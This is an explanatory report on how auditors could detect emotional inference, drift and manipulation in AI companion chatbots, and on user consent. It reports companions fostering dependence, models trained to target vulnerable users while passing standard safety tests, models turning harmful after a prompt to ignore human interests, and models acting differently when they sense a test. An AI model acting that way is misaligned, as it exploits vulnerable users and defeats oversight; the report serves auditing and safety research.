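The most detailed study of emotion in a deployed model is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions to get a direction for each one. These directions activated when a message implied a feeling without naming it. For example, the "desperate" direction activated on a message about an eviction notice after 18 months without work.

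In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a message from a user who says he feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. At a dangerous dose, activity along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers. A list of emotional words could not have separated the two versions, because their wording was almost identical.

The same example shows why such a reading is hard to interpret. The user wrote that he felt great, so the "terrified" activity probably reflected the danger of his situation, not his mood. A developer who recorded it as the user's fear would store false information about him. The model also had separate patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other participant's. Neither was tied specifically to the user or to Claude, so developers have to account for whose turn a probe is reading.

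Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of how a speaker felt, including feelings the speaker did not express. They trained a probe to choose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The probe was right 76% of the time when a character was hiding an emotion and 39% when the character talked about something neutral. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little emotional content, so the probe had apparently learned quirks of its training data.

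Researchers concluded that the emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant at that point in the text, and that the model can look back at earlier words to retrieve how someone felt. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that an emotional signal stays detectable in language models for hundreds of tokens (short pieces of text), which would cover a few messages. A companion that seems to remember a user's sadness from last month is probably drawing on a stored note or an old chat, so an auditor should check those first.

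Each model also needs its own probe. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) followed Anthropic's method but had to derive the emotion directions again for an open Llama model. An outside auditor could not apply a probe built for Llama to a commercial companion that runs on a different model.

### How far the results for demographics carry over

The methods work the same way for emotion as for age or education, and the objection about word counts applies here too. A probe can add much to a word count only when the meaning depends on context, as when "It's fine, I'm used to it" follows a forgotten birthday. If a user writes "I'm so lonely tonight", a word count will already detect the loneliness, and if she hides it completely, the model has nothing to infer it from.

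Emotion is also harder to label. A user's mood can change within a single reply, so one label may not fit every message in a conversation, as it does for age. Role-played sadness may also be more obvious than real sadness. Holmov and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained probes on messages with an explicit cue, such as "I don't have much money." On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Part of the drop may be because the labels for natural conversations came from the model's own answers instead of a stated fact.

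The 13 attributes included emotional state, with six options such as stressed, sad and neutral. A probe for emotional state is close to what an auditor of companions would want, but the main results average over all the attributes. One of the three models classified 82% of users as neutral, so a probe that always output "neutral" would match that model most of the time. The researchers have not yet tested the method on long interactions.

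Vulnerability is harder still to read, because it concerns how a user would respond to pressure. No published probe appears to read how easily a particular user can be manipulated. The closest attribute Holmov and colleagues studied is whether a user seems trusting or sceptical of AI. But the models represented trusting users in almost the same way as friendly and well-meaning ones, so a high reading for trust might only mean that the user is polite.

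Two other studies are closely related but do not read vulnerability. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) used probes in conversations about mental health, but trained them to predict the kind of reply the model gave, not the user's condition. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that had been made to turn romantic and exploit users who disclosed serious distress. The study ranked 518 groups of prompts by how unusual the model's activations were. Prompts about a parent's recent death scored almost seven standard deviations above the average, and the other top-ranked groups also concerned distress. The method detected that the model treated vulnerable users differently, but those users had openly described their troubles.

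### What outsiders can infer

Someone with no access to a companion's notes or activations may still learn part of what they contain. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that deal with other people on a user's behalf. They found that an outsider could infer the user's preferences and constraints from the assistant's visible choices. For example, a restaurant booking might reveal a dietary requirement to someone who cannot see the user's account, her chats or the assistant's profile of her.

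The leak occurred in several kinds of memory system, including three commercial-style memory services and a working personal agent. It was partial, because information that never affected a visible choice stayed hidden. But it weakens a common privacy argument for replacing old chats with short summaries. In earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, summarising reduced the leakage of exact planted text by 64% to 76%, but the assistant's choices can still reveal what the user meant.

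Defences that checked individual replies left a substantial amount of information recoverable. Stricter controls across a series of requests reduced the leak but made the assistant less useful to its owner.

Most companions talk only to their user, so outsiders have fewer chances to read a companion's picture of its user than they would with an assistant that sends emails and makes bookings. The risk increases if a companion takes on such tasks, or if the user's partner picks up the phone and chats with the companion. Li and colleagues studied assistants, so it is an extrapolation to say that a companion's manner could reveal a recent bereavement or money worries in the same way. Some leakage is hard to avoid, however, because notes can personalise a companion only by affecting its behaviour.

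## How would an auditor detect drift or manipulation?

An auditor can read a companion's notes or activations to see how the companion models a user at one moment. To detect drift, the auditor needs to compare this with how it models the user at another moment. Detecting manipulation also requires comparing what the change does for the operator with what it does for the user.

The auditor checks for estimate drift by comparing the software's record of a user's mood with her own reports. If the software puts her valence at −0.4 and she rates her mood at +0.2 the same evening, the gap is 0.6. If the gap widens over several months, the estimate is drifting. The auditor checks for behaviour drift by sending the same message, such as "Good night", to two copies of the companion, one with the user's history up to March and one with her history up to June, and comparing the replies.

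If the June reply is clingier, the auditor would check whether clingier replies score higher on the signal the operator trains on, and whether the user still wants them once she knows why the companion produces them. The replies fit the definition of manipulation if they score higher and she objects. If they score lower, the training signal is unlikely to be the cause.

An audit could make these comparisons in five steps:

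| Step | What it can reveal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the training objective and logs | What the operator rewards and what users saw | The operator's cooperation, or a legal power to demand records |
| 2. Replay fixed messages | Behaviour drift | Copies of old and new memories, and a way to run the companion on them |
| 3. Run matched pairs of histories | Different treatment of vulnerable users | Control of the memory, or pairs of ordinary accounts |
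| 4. Follow simulated users | Changes over many sessions | Ordinary accounts |
| 5. Check with consenting users | Estimate drift, and whether users approve | Users' chats and their own reports |

### What the operator rewards

The auditor would first ask the operator what data trains the reward model, what hidden instructions the companion receives, and when the model or memory system changed. Chai published a label that penalised farewells, and a detail like that would lead an auditor to examine how a companion says goodbye.

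Transcripts are a poor substitute for these records. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, used about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate which kinds of reply each chatbot favours. They caution that their method cannot recover a company's training objective.

Knowing the objective can also mislead an auditor. Chai's app produced relatively few manipulative farewells despite that label, so an incentive does not prove that the behaviour followed. An objective that looks harmless also does not account for instructions an operator adds later.

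HumaneBench, a test of whether chatbots protect users' wellbeing, ran 800 prompts on 15 models, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that the models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful after a simple prompt to ignore human interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to protect users' wellbeing. Newer models have replaced these, but an auditor should still test the finished companion with its instructions in place, since the underlying model may behave differently without them.

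### Reading a random sample

Once an auditor has the logs, the obvious approach is to read a random sample of conversations. If 1% of conversations are harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. This falls just below 5% at 299 conversations, so the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful conversation. If only 0.1% are harmful, the auditor needs to read 2,995 conversations for the same chance.

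The calculation assumes that conversations are independent draws. Suppose a companion harms 2% of its users, in half of their conversations, so that 1% of all conversations are still harmful. An auditor who reads ten conversations from each of 30 users has read 300 conversations but has only a 45% chance of including an affected user. Reading one conversation from each of 300 users gives a better chance of finding harm, but it doesn't show how any user's conversations change over time.

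Few auditors can read thousands of intimate chats, so they usually have a language model act as judge and flag the harmful ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9 harmful conversations and about 50 harmless ones. The judge still saves work, because a person can read those 59 conversations to find the harmful ones. But an auditor who treated the share of flagged conversations as the rate of harm would report 5.9% when the true rate is 1%.

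Published accuracy figures for judges need the same care. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) reports that its judge was 86.8% accurate against human labels on 250 exchanges. In the full data, the judge marked 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful. If the true share was similar, labeling every reply harmless would have been about 85% accurate.

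*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.95 for agreement between its judge and human annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is more informative than raw percentage agreement because it accounts for chance. *AICompanionBench* (2026) provides companion conversations with detailed safety labels, so researchers can test judges on the same material.

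### Detectors of reliance and persuasion

Some tools check for more specific signs of trouble than "harmful". *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 things users say or do that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the companion decide whether their feelings are justified. A separate list covers 35 kinds of harm the relationship can cause. Annotators applied both lists to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play.

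Nguyen and colleagues found at least one sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of users' turns, and observable harm in 10.5% of the conversations. Five conversations contained 61% of all the turns with signs of overreliance, so an auditor who read a small random sample could easily miss most of them. The most common sign was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is hardly alarming on its own, and they stress that no single behaviour establishes harm.

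The researchers then tested whether open language models could detect the 14 behaviours. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). Twelve behaviours reached the study's threshold of 0.70 in at least one set-up. Their best scores ranged from 0.70 for treating the AI as a genuine companion to 1.00 for feeling less alone, though the latter score is based on seven examples. No set-up found any of the five turns in which users indicated that they did not need to talk to other people, which is one of the signs an auditor would most want to catch.

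These scores come from test sets in which one turn in five showed the behaviour, which is much rarer in real conversations. The detector for emotional dependence scored 0.78. If its precision and recall were both 0.78, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the turns without the behaviour. In the whole collection, 178 of 12,726 user turns showed emotional dependence. At the same error rates, the detector would find about 140 of them and raise about 680 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in six would be real. The true share may be higher, because half the negative examples in the test showed other signs of overreliance, which made them unusually hard to distinguish from emotional dependence.

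The detectors also analyze only the user's messages. A lonely man may tell a companion that it is the only one he can talk to, even if it has done nothing to manipulate him. More alarms over time would suggest that he relies on the companion more, but would not show that it caused this.

Liao and colleagues built a detector for the companion's side of the conversation and trained it on replies that had failed their safety test. Its F1 score, averaged across categories, was 68 out of 100, compared with 37 for an existing safety model using the same policy. The detector was trained on simulated conversations, so an auditor would have to check it again on real ones.

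An auditor can use probes to look for persuasion as it happens in a conversation. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) ran finished conversations through a small open Llama model and trained probes on its activations, using about 100 generated conversations per category. Because the probes read the Llama model's activations, an auditor needs only a transcript, not access to the companion's activations. But the probes measure only what the text contains, so they can't show what the companion had inferred.

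On generated dialogues, the probe separated persuaded from unpersuaded people perfectly at the second-to-last turn. On real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, it did best around the middle and worse near the end. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its reading dropped when the person refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!", a kind of pleasantry that is common in companion chats. The labels for the type of persuasion were also unreliable, since GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed with a kappa of only 0.33. Even an accurate persuasion probe would give a high reading whether a companion talked a user into calling her sister or out of it.

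### Replaying the same messages

Detectors run on old logs compare different conversations, in which both the user and the companion may have changed. In a replay, the auditor loads a copy of the companion's memory of the user from each date and sends the same messages each time, collecting many replies to each message because a language model's answers vary. The auditor uses copies because test messages sent to the real account would enter its memory.

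*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) provides 368 ready-made messages covering 31 behaviours found in Reddit posts about companionship, such as telling the AI that it is the only one who truly understands. The researchers sorted replies by whether they encouraged companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither, and found encouragement much more common in all four models they tested. INTIMA uses single messages, so its published scores describe how a model answers a stranger. An auditor could measure drift by sending the same messages with the March memory and again with the June memory.

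If the operator also kept the March version of the language model, the auditor can separate the effect of memory from that of retraining. Suppose the share of clingy replies to "Good night" came out as follows:

| Language model | March memory | June memory |
|---|---|---|
| March version | 5% | 20% |
| June version | 8% | 24% |

In this invented example, the newer memory adds 15 or 16 percentage points with either model, while retraining adds only 3 or 4. Most of the drift would therefore come from what the companion has stored about this user.

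An auditor using replays can mistake a sensible response for a fault. If the user's father died in May, a good companion should answer her differently in June. The auditor can check for this by removing one note at a time. If the clingy replies persist without the note about her father but disappear without the note "stays longer when I say I missed her", the companion is responding to her habits rather than her grief.

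### Pairs that differ in one sign of vulnerability

A replay for one user shows how the companion changed towards her, but not whether it treats vulnerable users differently. To test that, the auditor makes two copies of a user's history that differ in one detail. In one copy she sees friends every week, and in the other she has nobody to see. Both simulated users then send the companion the same messages.

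Matched pairs work better than random samples partly because the auditor doesn't have to wait for a vulnerable user to appear. Suppose again that the companion harms 2% of users, in half of their conversations, and never harms anyone else. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about four from affected users, two of them harmful. The judge described above would flag about 12 conversations, nearly all of them wrongly. In the 200 conversations from 100 matched pairs, it would flag about 48 of the vulnerable users' conversations and 5 of the others.

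The comparison also removes most of the damage from false alarms, because they occur on both sides:

difference in alarm rates = (0.90 − 0.05) × difference in harm rates

When harm is rare, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations adds about the same number of false flags to each side. More harm leaves fewer harmless conversations to flag wrongly, and the formula corrects for this. If the companion caused harm in 10% of conversations with vulnerable users and in none of the others, the auditor would need about 180 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences would require more pairs.

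The arithmetic depends on the judge making errors at the same rate on both sides. A judge shown that the user "has nobody to see" may rate a kind reply as sinister, so the auditor should hide the altered detail from it where possible. Some differences between the two sides may also be justified. More warmth towards an isolated user could be appropriate, but advice to stop seeing people would not be, so the auditor has to judge the direction of the difference as well as its size.

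Williams and colleagues found that models trained to target a few users kept their ordinary scores on standard safety tests, and this design addresses that problem. Some existing audits come close to it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses matched teen and adult scenarios in simulated conversations. ImpactBench's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* reports that models showed helpful behaviour in 69% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53%. Comparing each teen scenario with its adult counterpart could reveal targeting, which these averages cannot show.

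*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* varies simulated users by psychiatric vulnerability and intent. Its auditing software can roll a conversation back to an earlier point, so a researcher could try a different message from there.

A clean audit result covers only the user cues that the auditor tested. The models in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target users by their favourite colour when that was the available cue. A companion might target users who write late at night or make spelling mistakes, and an auditor who tested only mentions of loneliness would miss it.

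### Simulated users over many sessions

Matched pairs start from histories that the auditor wrote. The auditor needs users who keep coming back to see what kind of history a companion produces. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* explains that single-reply checks are weak here because a sequence passes if every reply stays below the threshold for harm.

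Outsiders can audit a companion app through ordinary accounts. Juneja and Lomidze opened paid Replika accounts and automated the website, since most companion apps have no API. A language model played nine people with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, using descriptions that a clinical psychologist had helped choose. Each account started with neutral introductory exchanges so that Replika would not treat the user as a stranger. The simulated users then worked through scenarios of up to 15 turns.

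In the test scenarios, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, mostly because it supported or mirrored something it should have questioned. For example, when a depressed user talked of withdrawing from people, it replied, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Under the same procedure, 35.7% of Character.ai's replies were harmful. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users receive such replies.

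Liao and colleagues tested ten models as companions in 1,300 invented situations, each with a simulated user whose instructions were to press for a particular harmful behaviour. The average share of conversations with an unsafe reply rose with length:

| Replies from the companion | Conversations with an unsafe reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 28.1% |

At seven replies, the rates ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. The rise may not be behaviour drift, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply.

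The simulated users also seem to have applied pressure more gradually in the longer conversations. Only about 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations became unsafe at the first reply. That is under 5% of all seven-reply conversations and about half the rate in the one-reply test, where the simulated user presumably had to apply all its pressure in a single message. The results are good evidence that one-reply tests miss most failures. To measure drift, the auditor would have to send the same message early and late in the relationship and compare the answers.

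Simulated users are especially useful for that purpose because the auditor can keep them the same. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses fixed rules drawn from psychological theory to control how a simulated conversation develops, which makes runs easier to compare. If a simulated user's mood and circumstances stay constant for 50 sessions and the companion's replies become clingier, the user cannot have caused the change.

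A simulated user may react in ways that no person would, and a model may behave better if it treats the conversation as a test. Petri, an automated auditing tool, therefore scores conversations for realism and for signs that the model treated them as tests. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the background material that researchers give it. An auditor should repeat the test with different simulators and materials before trusting a small difference between companions.

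### Checking with real users

Only real users can report how they felt, so the last step needs people who agree to share their chats and answer questions about their mood. Such data are scarce. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that used court documents and simulated conversations because chats with AI are usually private. Donated histories can also be very short. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had histories spanning no more than about two and a half hours. People who donate chats may also differ from those who keep theirs private.

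Chu and colleagues provide the best measurement of behaviour drift with real people. They analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1 over four weeks, with memory that lasted between sessions. A language model labelled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it showed, if any, and each reply by type. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was, given the user's state.

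When users expressed inner distress, such as feeling worthless, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The probability of a reply that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere rose by nearly 4 points a week, but very few of the added replies challenged what the user had said. The labelling model detected 80% of the follow-up questions, and 80% of the replies it labelled as follow-up questions were labelled correctly. It detected only about a third of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere, so these were more common than the figures suggest.

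This is behaviour drift, but it doesn't look like manipulation for engagement. A chatbot optimised to prolong conversations would be unlikely to ask fewer questions and send people elsewhere. The chatbot may still have served distressed users badly. All participants had the version with memory, so the study cannot show whether stored history caused the change.

### When the user has really changed

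A companion can appear to drift when only the mix of its user's messages has changed. Suppose it asks follow-up questions after 40% of distressed messages and 20% of others. In the first week, half of a user's messages are distressed, so it asks follow-up questions after 30% of messages overall. By the fourth week she feels better and only a fifth are distressed. The overall rate falls to 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%, although the rate for each kind of message hasn't changed.

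An auditor can correct for this by applying the fourth week's habits to the first week's mix of messages, which brings the figure back to 30%. Chu and colleagues made this correction and still found the decline. They also detected no shift in the mix from week to week.

The correction is only as good as the categories it uses. "I feel awful" and a long account of a divorce may both count as distress, but the account leaves less to ask about. If people explain themselves more fully as the weeks pass, asking fewer questions could be reasonable. Chu and colleagues had one measure of how much users disclosed, and it changed in a direction that would hide some of the decline in questions. They acknowledge that subtler changes within a category could still matter.

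Checking estimates for drift poses a similar difficulty. A note that a user is lonely may be wrong in March but right by June, either because her friends moved away or because the companion discouraged her from seeing them. Monthly reports would show that she had become lonelier but not why.

An auditor can establish that a companion treats two histories differently, because the auditor controls the only difference between them. To learn whether that treatment makes people lonelier, the operator would have to randomly assign consenting users to versions with and without the behaviour, then compare how lonely they report being some months later. Even then, the results would be group averages, which could not show whether the companion caused a particular user's loneliness if, for example, her friends had also moved away.

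## When does a user's consent stop being meaningful?

If an auditor finds that a companion has grown clingier as it learned about a user, the user may say that she knows and likes it that way. Her answer matters because influence counts as manipulation only if the person would reject it once she saw how it worked. But the companion may have shaped her answer, or she may have agreed to something quite different a year earlier.

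### What valid consent requires

In medicine and research, consent is valid when a person has the relevant information, understands it, has the mental capacity to decide, does so without undue pressure, and can withdraw later. A patient who agrees to a knee operation can usually meet these conditions in an afternoon. Unlike a companion AI that adapts to its user through regular conversation, the operation stays the same after she signs the form, and the surgeon doesn't message her every day.

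A companion's user cannot have all the relevant information when she signs up, because some of it doesn't exist yet. She can agree to "personalisation", but not to a particular inference that the software will draw in six months. She knowingly tells the companion about her sister, but the software derives the note "stays longer when I say I missed her" from her behaviour. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026), 40 state attorneys general told a bankruptcy court in October 2026 that Character.AI's owner stores users' inferred ages and emotional disclosures, and uses such data for personalisation, monetisation and training.

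Understanding requires more than being told. A user may remember that her companion is software and still misjudge how it will affect her. Freire and colleagues argue that this knowledge may not stop people from responding as though the software had a mind. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

A companion can pressure users by making a request part of their relationship. An app might ask to read the user's calendar on a plain settings screen, or the companion might say, "I'd feel closer to you if I knew what your week looked like." The permission is the same, but refusing the companion feels like hurting someone. An operator can also apply pressure by making the product worse for people who refuse. *AI Companions* (Polgar and Ferentinos) describes a non-scientific survey of 108 people in which some respondents called for consent "without service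 degradation". That is hard to achieve for memory, because a companion without it will forget personal details, such as the fact that the user has a sister.

A person's capacity to consent varies with the decision and the moment. Someone who can decide sensibly about a subscription in the afternoon may be unable to do so at three in the morning during a panic attack. The companion is available at both times, and its record of the user's behavior may show when they are more likely to pay.

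The user can usually withdraw her consent by deleting the app, but by then she may be attached to the companion, which may also send pleading messages when she says goodbye. In practice, she also can't take back all of her consent, because deleting her account doesn't remove the influence of her conversations from a model the developer has already trained on them.

### Replika's change in February 2023

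On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Luka, the company behind the app, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), Luka did not alert users before the change.

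About half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Many described the change as rejection or heartbreak, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the emotional tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts increased by 11 percentage points, but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. A later update that added a feature produced no such increase, so users were probably reacting to this particular change.

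*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in this research, the share of posts related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. If these shares refer to the same posts, the number rose from about 4 to about 63. The rise is real but involves few posts, and people who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user.

In a separate survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things forever. They rated how much they would mourn each loss, giving their companion 64 out of 100, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favourite app, so the difference lay more in grief than in disappointment.

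These findings suggest that the right to delete a companion gives an attached user less freedom than it seems to, because she would grieve the loss. The evidence is indirect, since a person who chooses to leave may suffer less than one whose companion suddenly rejects her. The episode also shows how little the original agreement covered, because users had consented to one companion and Luka replaced it overnight with one that behaved differently. Luka made the change partly to protect children, but the change also took away a feature that adults had chosen and paid for.

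A sale can change the terms even more. Character.AI's owner went into bankruptcy in 2026, and by 25 November state attorneys general were trying to stop an auction of its users' chat histories. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories* that officials said the sale would include explicit conversations with children. Someone who confided in a character in 2024 may have accepted terms that allowed such a transfer, but she could hardly have weighed what an unknown buyer might do with the conversation.

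### Which version of the person decides?

Asking again after every change would solve much of this problem if the user's preferences stayed the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when a system can change them. In their mathematical model, a person scores each thing the system does according to her state of mind, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The total over H steps is:

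total = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the system's action, and R is the person's score for the action and the situation that follows. The total depends on whether θ is the person's state of mind at the beginning, at each step, or at the end.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The scores he gives over three steps add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

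Something similar could happen with a companion. Suppose that in January a user rates an evening with friends at 6 out of 10 and an evening with her companion at 3. The companion keeps telling her that her friends don't understand her, and she starts spending every evening with it. From April onwards she rates the companion at 8 and her friends at only 3. With these illustrative numbers, her average evening over the year scores as follows:

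| Whose ratings count | A year with friends, without the influence | A year with the companion, with the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in January | 6 | 3 |
| Hers at the time of each evening | 6 | 6.75 |
| Hers in December | 6 | 8 |

The user would call the year a failure in January and a success in December. The middle row also depends on how far ahead the operator looks. Over the first six months, her ratings at the time average only 5.5, so the influence wouldn't be worthwhile. But a shorter horizon doesn't always help. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait brings its reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future is more likely to use it.

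They ask what a system should maximise and do not discuss consent, but each row of the table matches a way of obtaining consent. Asking for consent beforehand leaves the decision to the user as she was in January. This protects her friendships, but it can also hold her to preferences she would have had good reason to drop. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns at the outset what its user, Charlie, wants and is then trained to provide it. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

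Asking a user afterwards whether she endorses the companion's influence would catch cases where she regrets the year she spent with it. But this test permits any influence that works, because the more completely the companion has changed what she wants, the more warmly she will approve. Carroll and colleagues note that standard training on people's ratings resembles this rule, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade them.

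Continuing consent means asking users to consent again every month or so. This works well against abrupt changes like Replika's, which give people something definite to refuse, but badly against gradual influence, because months of talking to the companion may already have shaped how they answer. Each month's change may also seem too small to object to, and people tend to click through prompts they see often.

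The strictest rule Carroll and colleagues consider allows a system to influence someone only if every version of her, including those she could become, is at least as satisfied with the result as she would be if the system did nothing. In the example above, the user in January scores the companion's year at 3 and the alternative at 6, so the rule forbids the influence. It would allow the companion to suggest messaging a friend on an empty evening, provided she would prefer that to sitting alone both in January and in December. But in many situations no action satisfies every version, so the system might do nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either permitted bad influence or was too cautious to be useful.

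An operator could combine the three kinds of consent by respecting limits the user set in advance, asking again when the product changes, and asking once more after she has spent a few weeks away from the companion. The break might let some of the companion's influence fade, but it wouldn't return her to how she was in January. If she misses the companion badly enough, she may also say yes just to end the break.

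### Children and teenagers

Parents usually consent on behalf of children, whose judgement is still developing. But a parent can approve a companion app without ever seeing the relationship their child forms with it. Polgar and Ferentinos cite Common Sense Media research in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so regularly. The figures don't measure how often this use causes harm.

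Much of the public evidence about serious harm to minors comes from lawsuits, whose claims remain allegations unless a court tests them. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She alleged that his relationship with the app's characters caused him to withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

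In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not available. Google had earlier said that it played no part in designing or managing Character.AI's model (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*). Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots contributed to anyone's death.

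Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character.AI in January 2026 and filed an unredacted complaint in October. The complaint alleges that the company put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing and that some characters encouraged self-harm. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* cautions that the circumstances of the quoted chats are unclear. This matters because a reply that a tester deliberately provoked is different evidence from the same reply that a child came across by accident.

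OpenAI faces similar claims. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued the company after their son died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods. OpenAI has said it takes safety seriously, and it has added parental controls. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, filed another wrongful death suit. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join a group of ChatGPT lawsuits that a court in San Francisco is handling together.

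Character.AI said in autumn 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having back-and-forth conversations with its characters. But the restriction is voluntary, and states warn that a buyer could reverse it (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Enforcing it also requires the company to know which users are children. If the company estimates age from how people write, it has to infer information that they never knowingly supplied.

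### People with dementia or an intellectual disability

There is least evidence about people with dementia or an intellectual disability. No trial appears to have tested whether they understand what an adaptive companion records, or whether they can refuse its requests. Some of Polgar and Ferentinos's respondents expected companions to help older and neurodivergent people with reminders and conversation, provided the software didn't pose as human, but these were the opinions of people interested in technology policy.

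Neither condition removes capacity altogether. A man with early dementia may be able to decide that he enjoys talking to a companion in the evening, yet unable to follow how a subscription renews or what happens to his chats. He may also agree on Monday and forget by Thursday, while the companion's written memory would keep both his agreement and what he disclosed. He would then be bound by an agreement he can't remember and so can't easily withdraw from.

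A relative could decide for a user who has lost the capacity to consent, but his earlier wishes may conflict with his present comfort. For example, he may have despised chatbots all his life and now be calmer whenever he talks to one. Both the wishes and the comfort count for something, and Carroll and colleagues' model does not determine which should count for more. A person with a lifelong intellectual disability may have no earlier, more capable self to consult, so his reactions over time, and explanations he can follow, matter more than any form a relative signs.

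### People in psychosis or mania

There are more cases here, though most are anecdotes or allegations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. The paper describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who came to believe that he lived in a false universe and cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. Collections of cases like this one can't show how often such spirals occur or how many would have happened anyway.

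Help Net Security describes an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users whom researchers selected because they had poor outcomes. The analysis found sycophantic behaviour in over 70% of messages, and the chatbots were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. Because of how the users were selected, these rates don't describe ordinary conversations, but they do suggest that chatbots often went along with people in a severe crisis.

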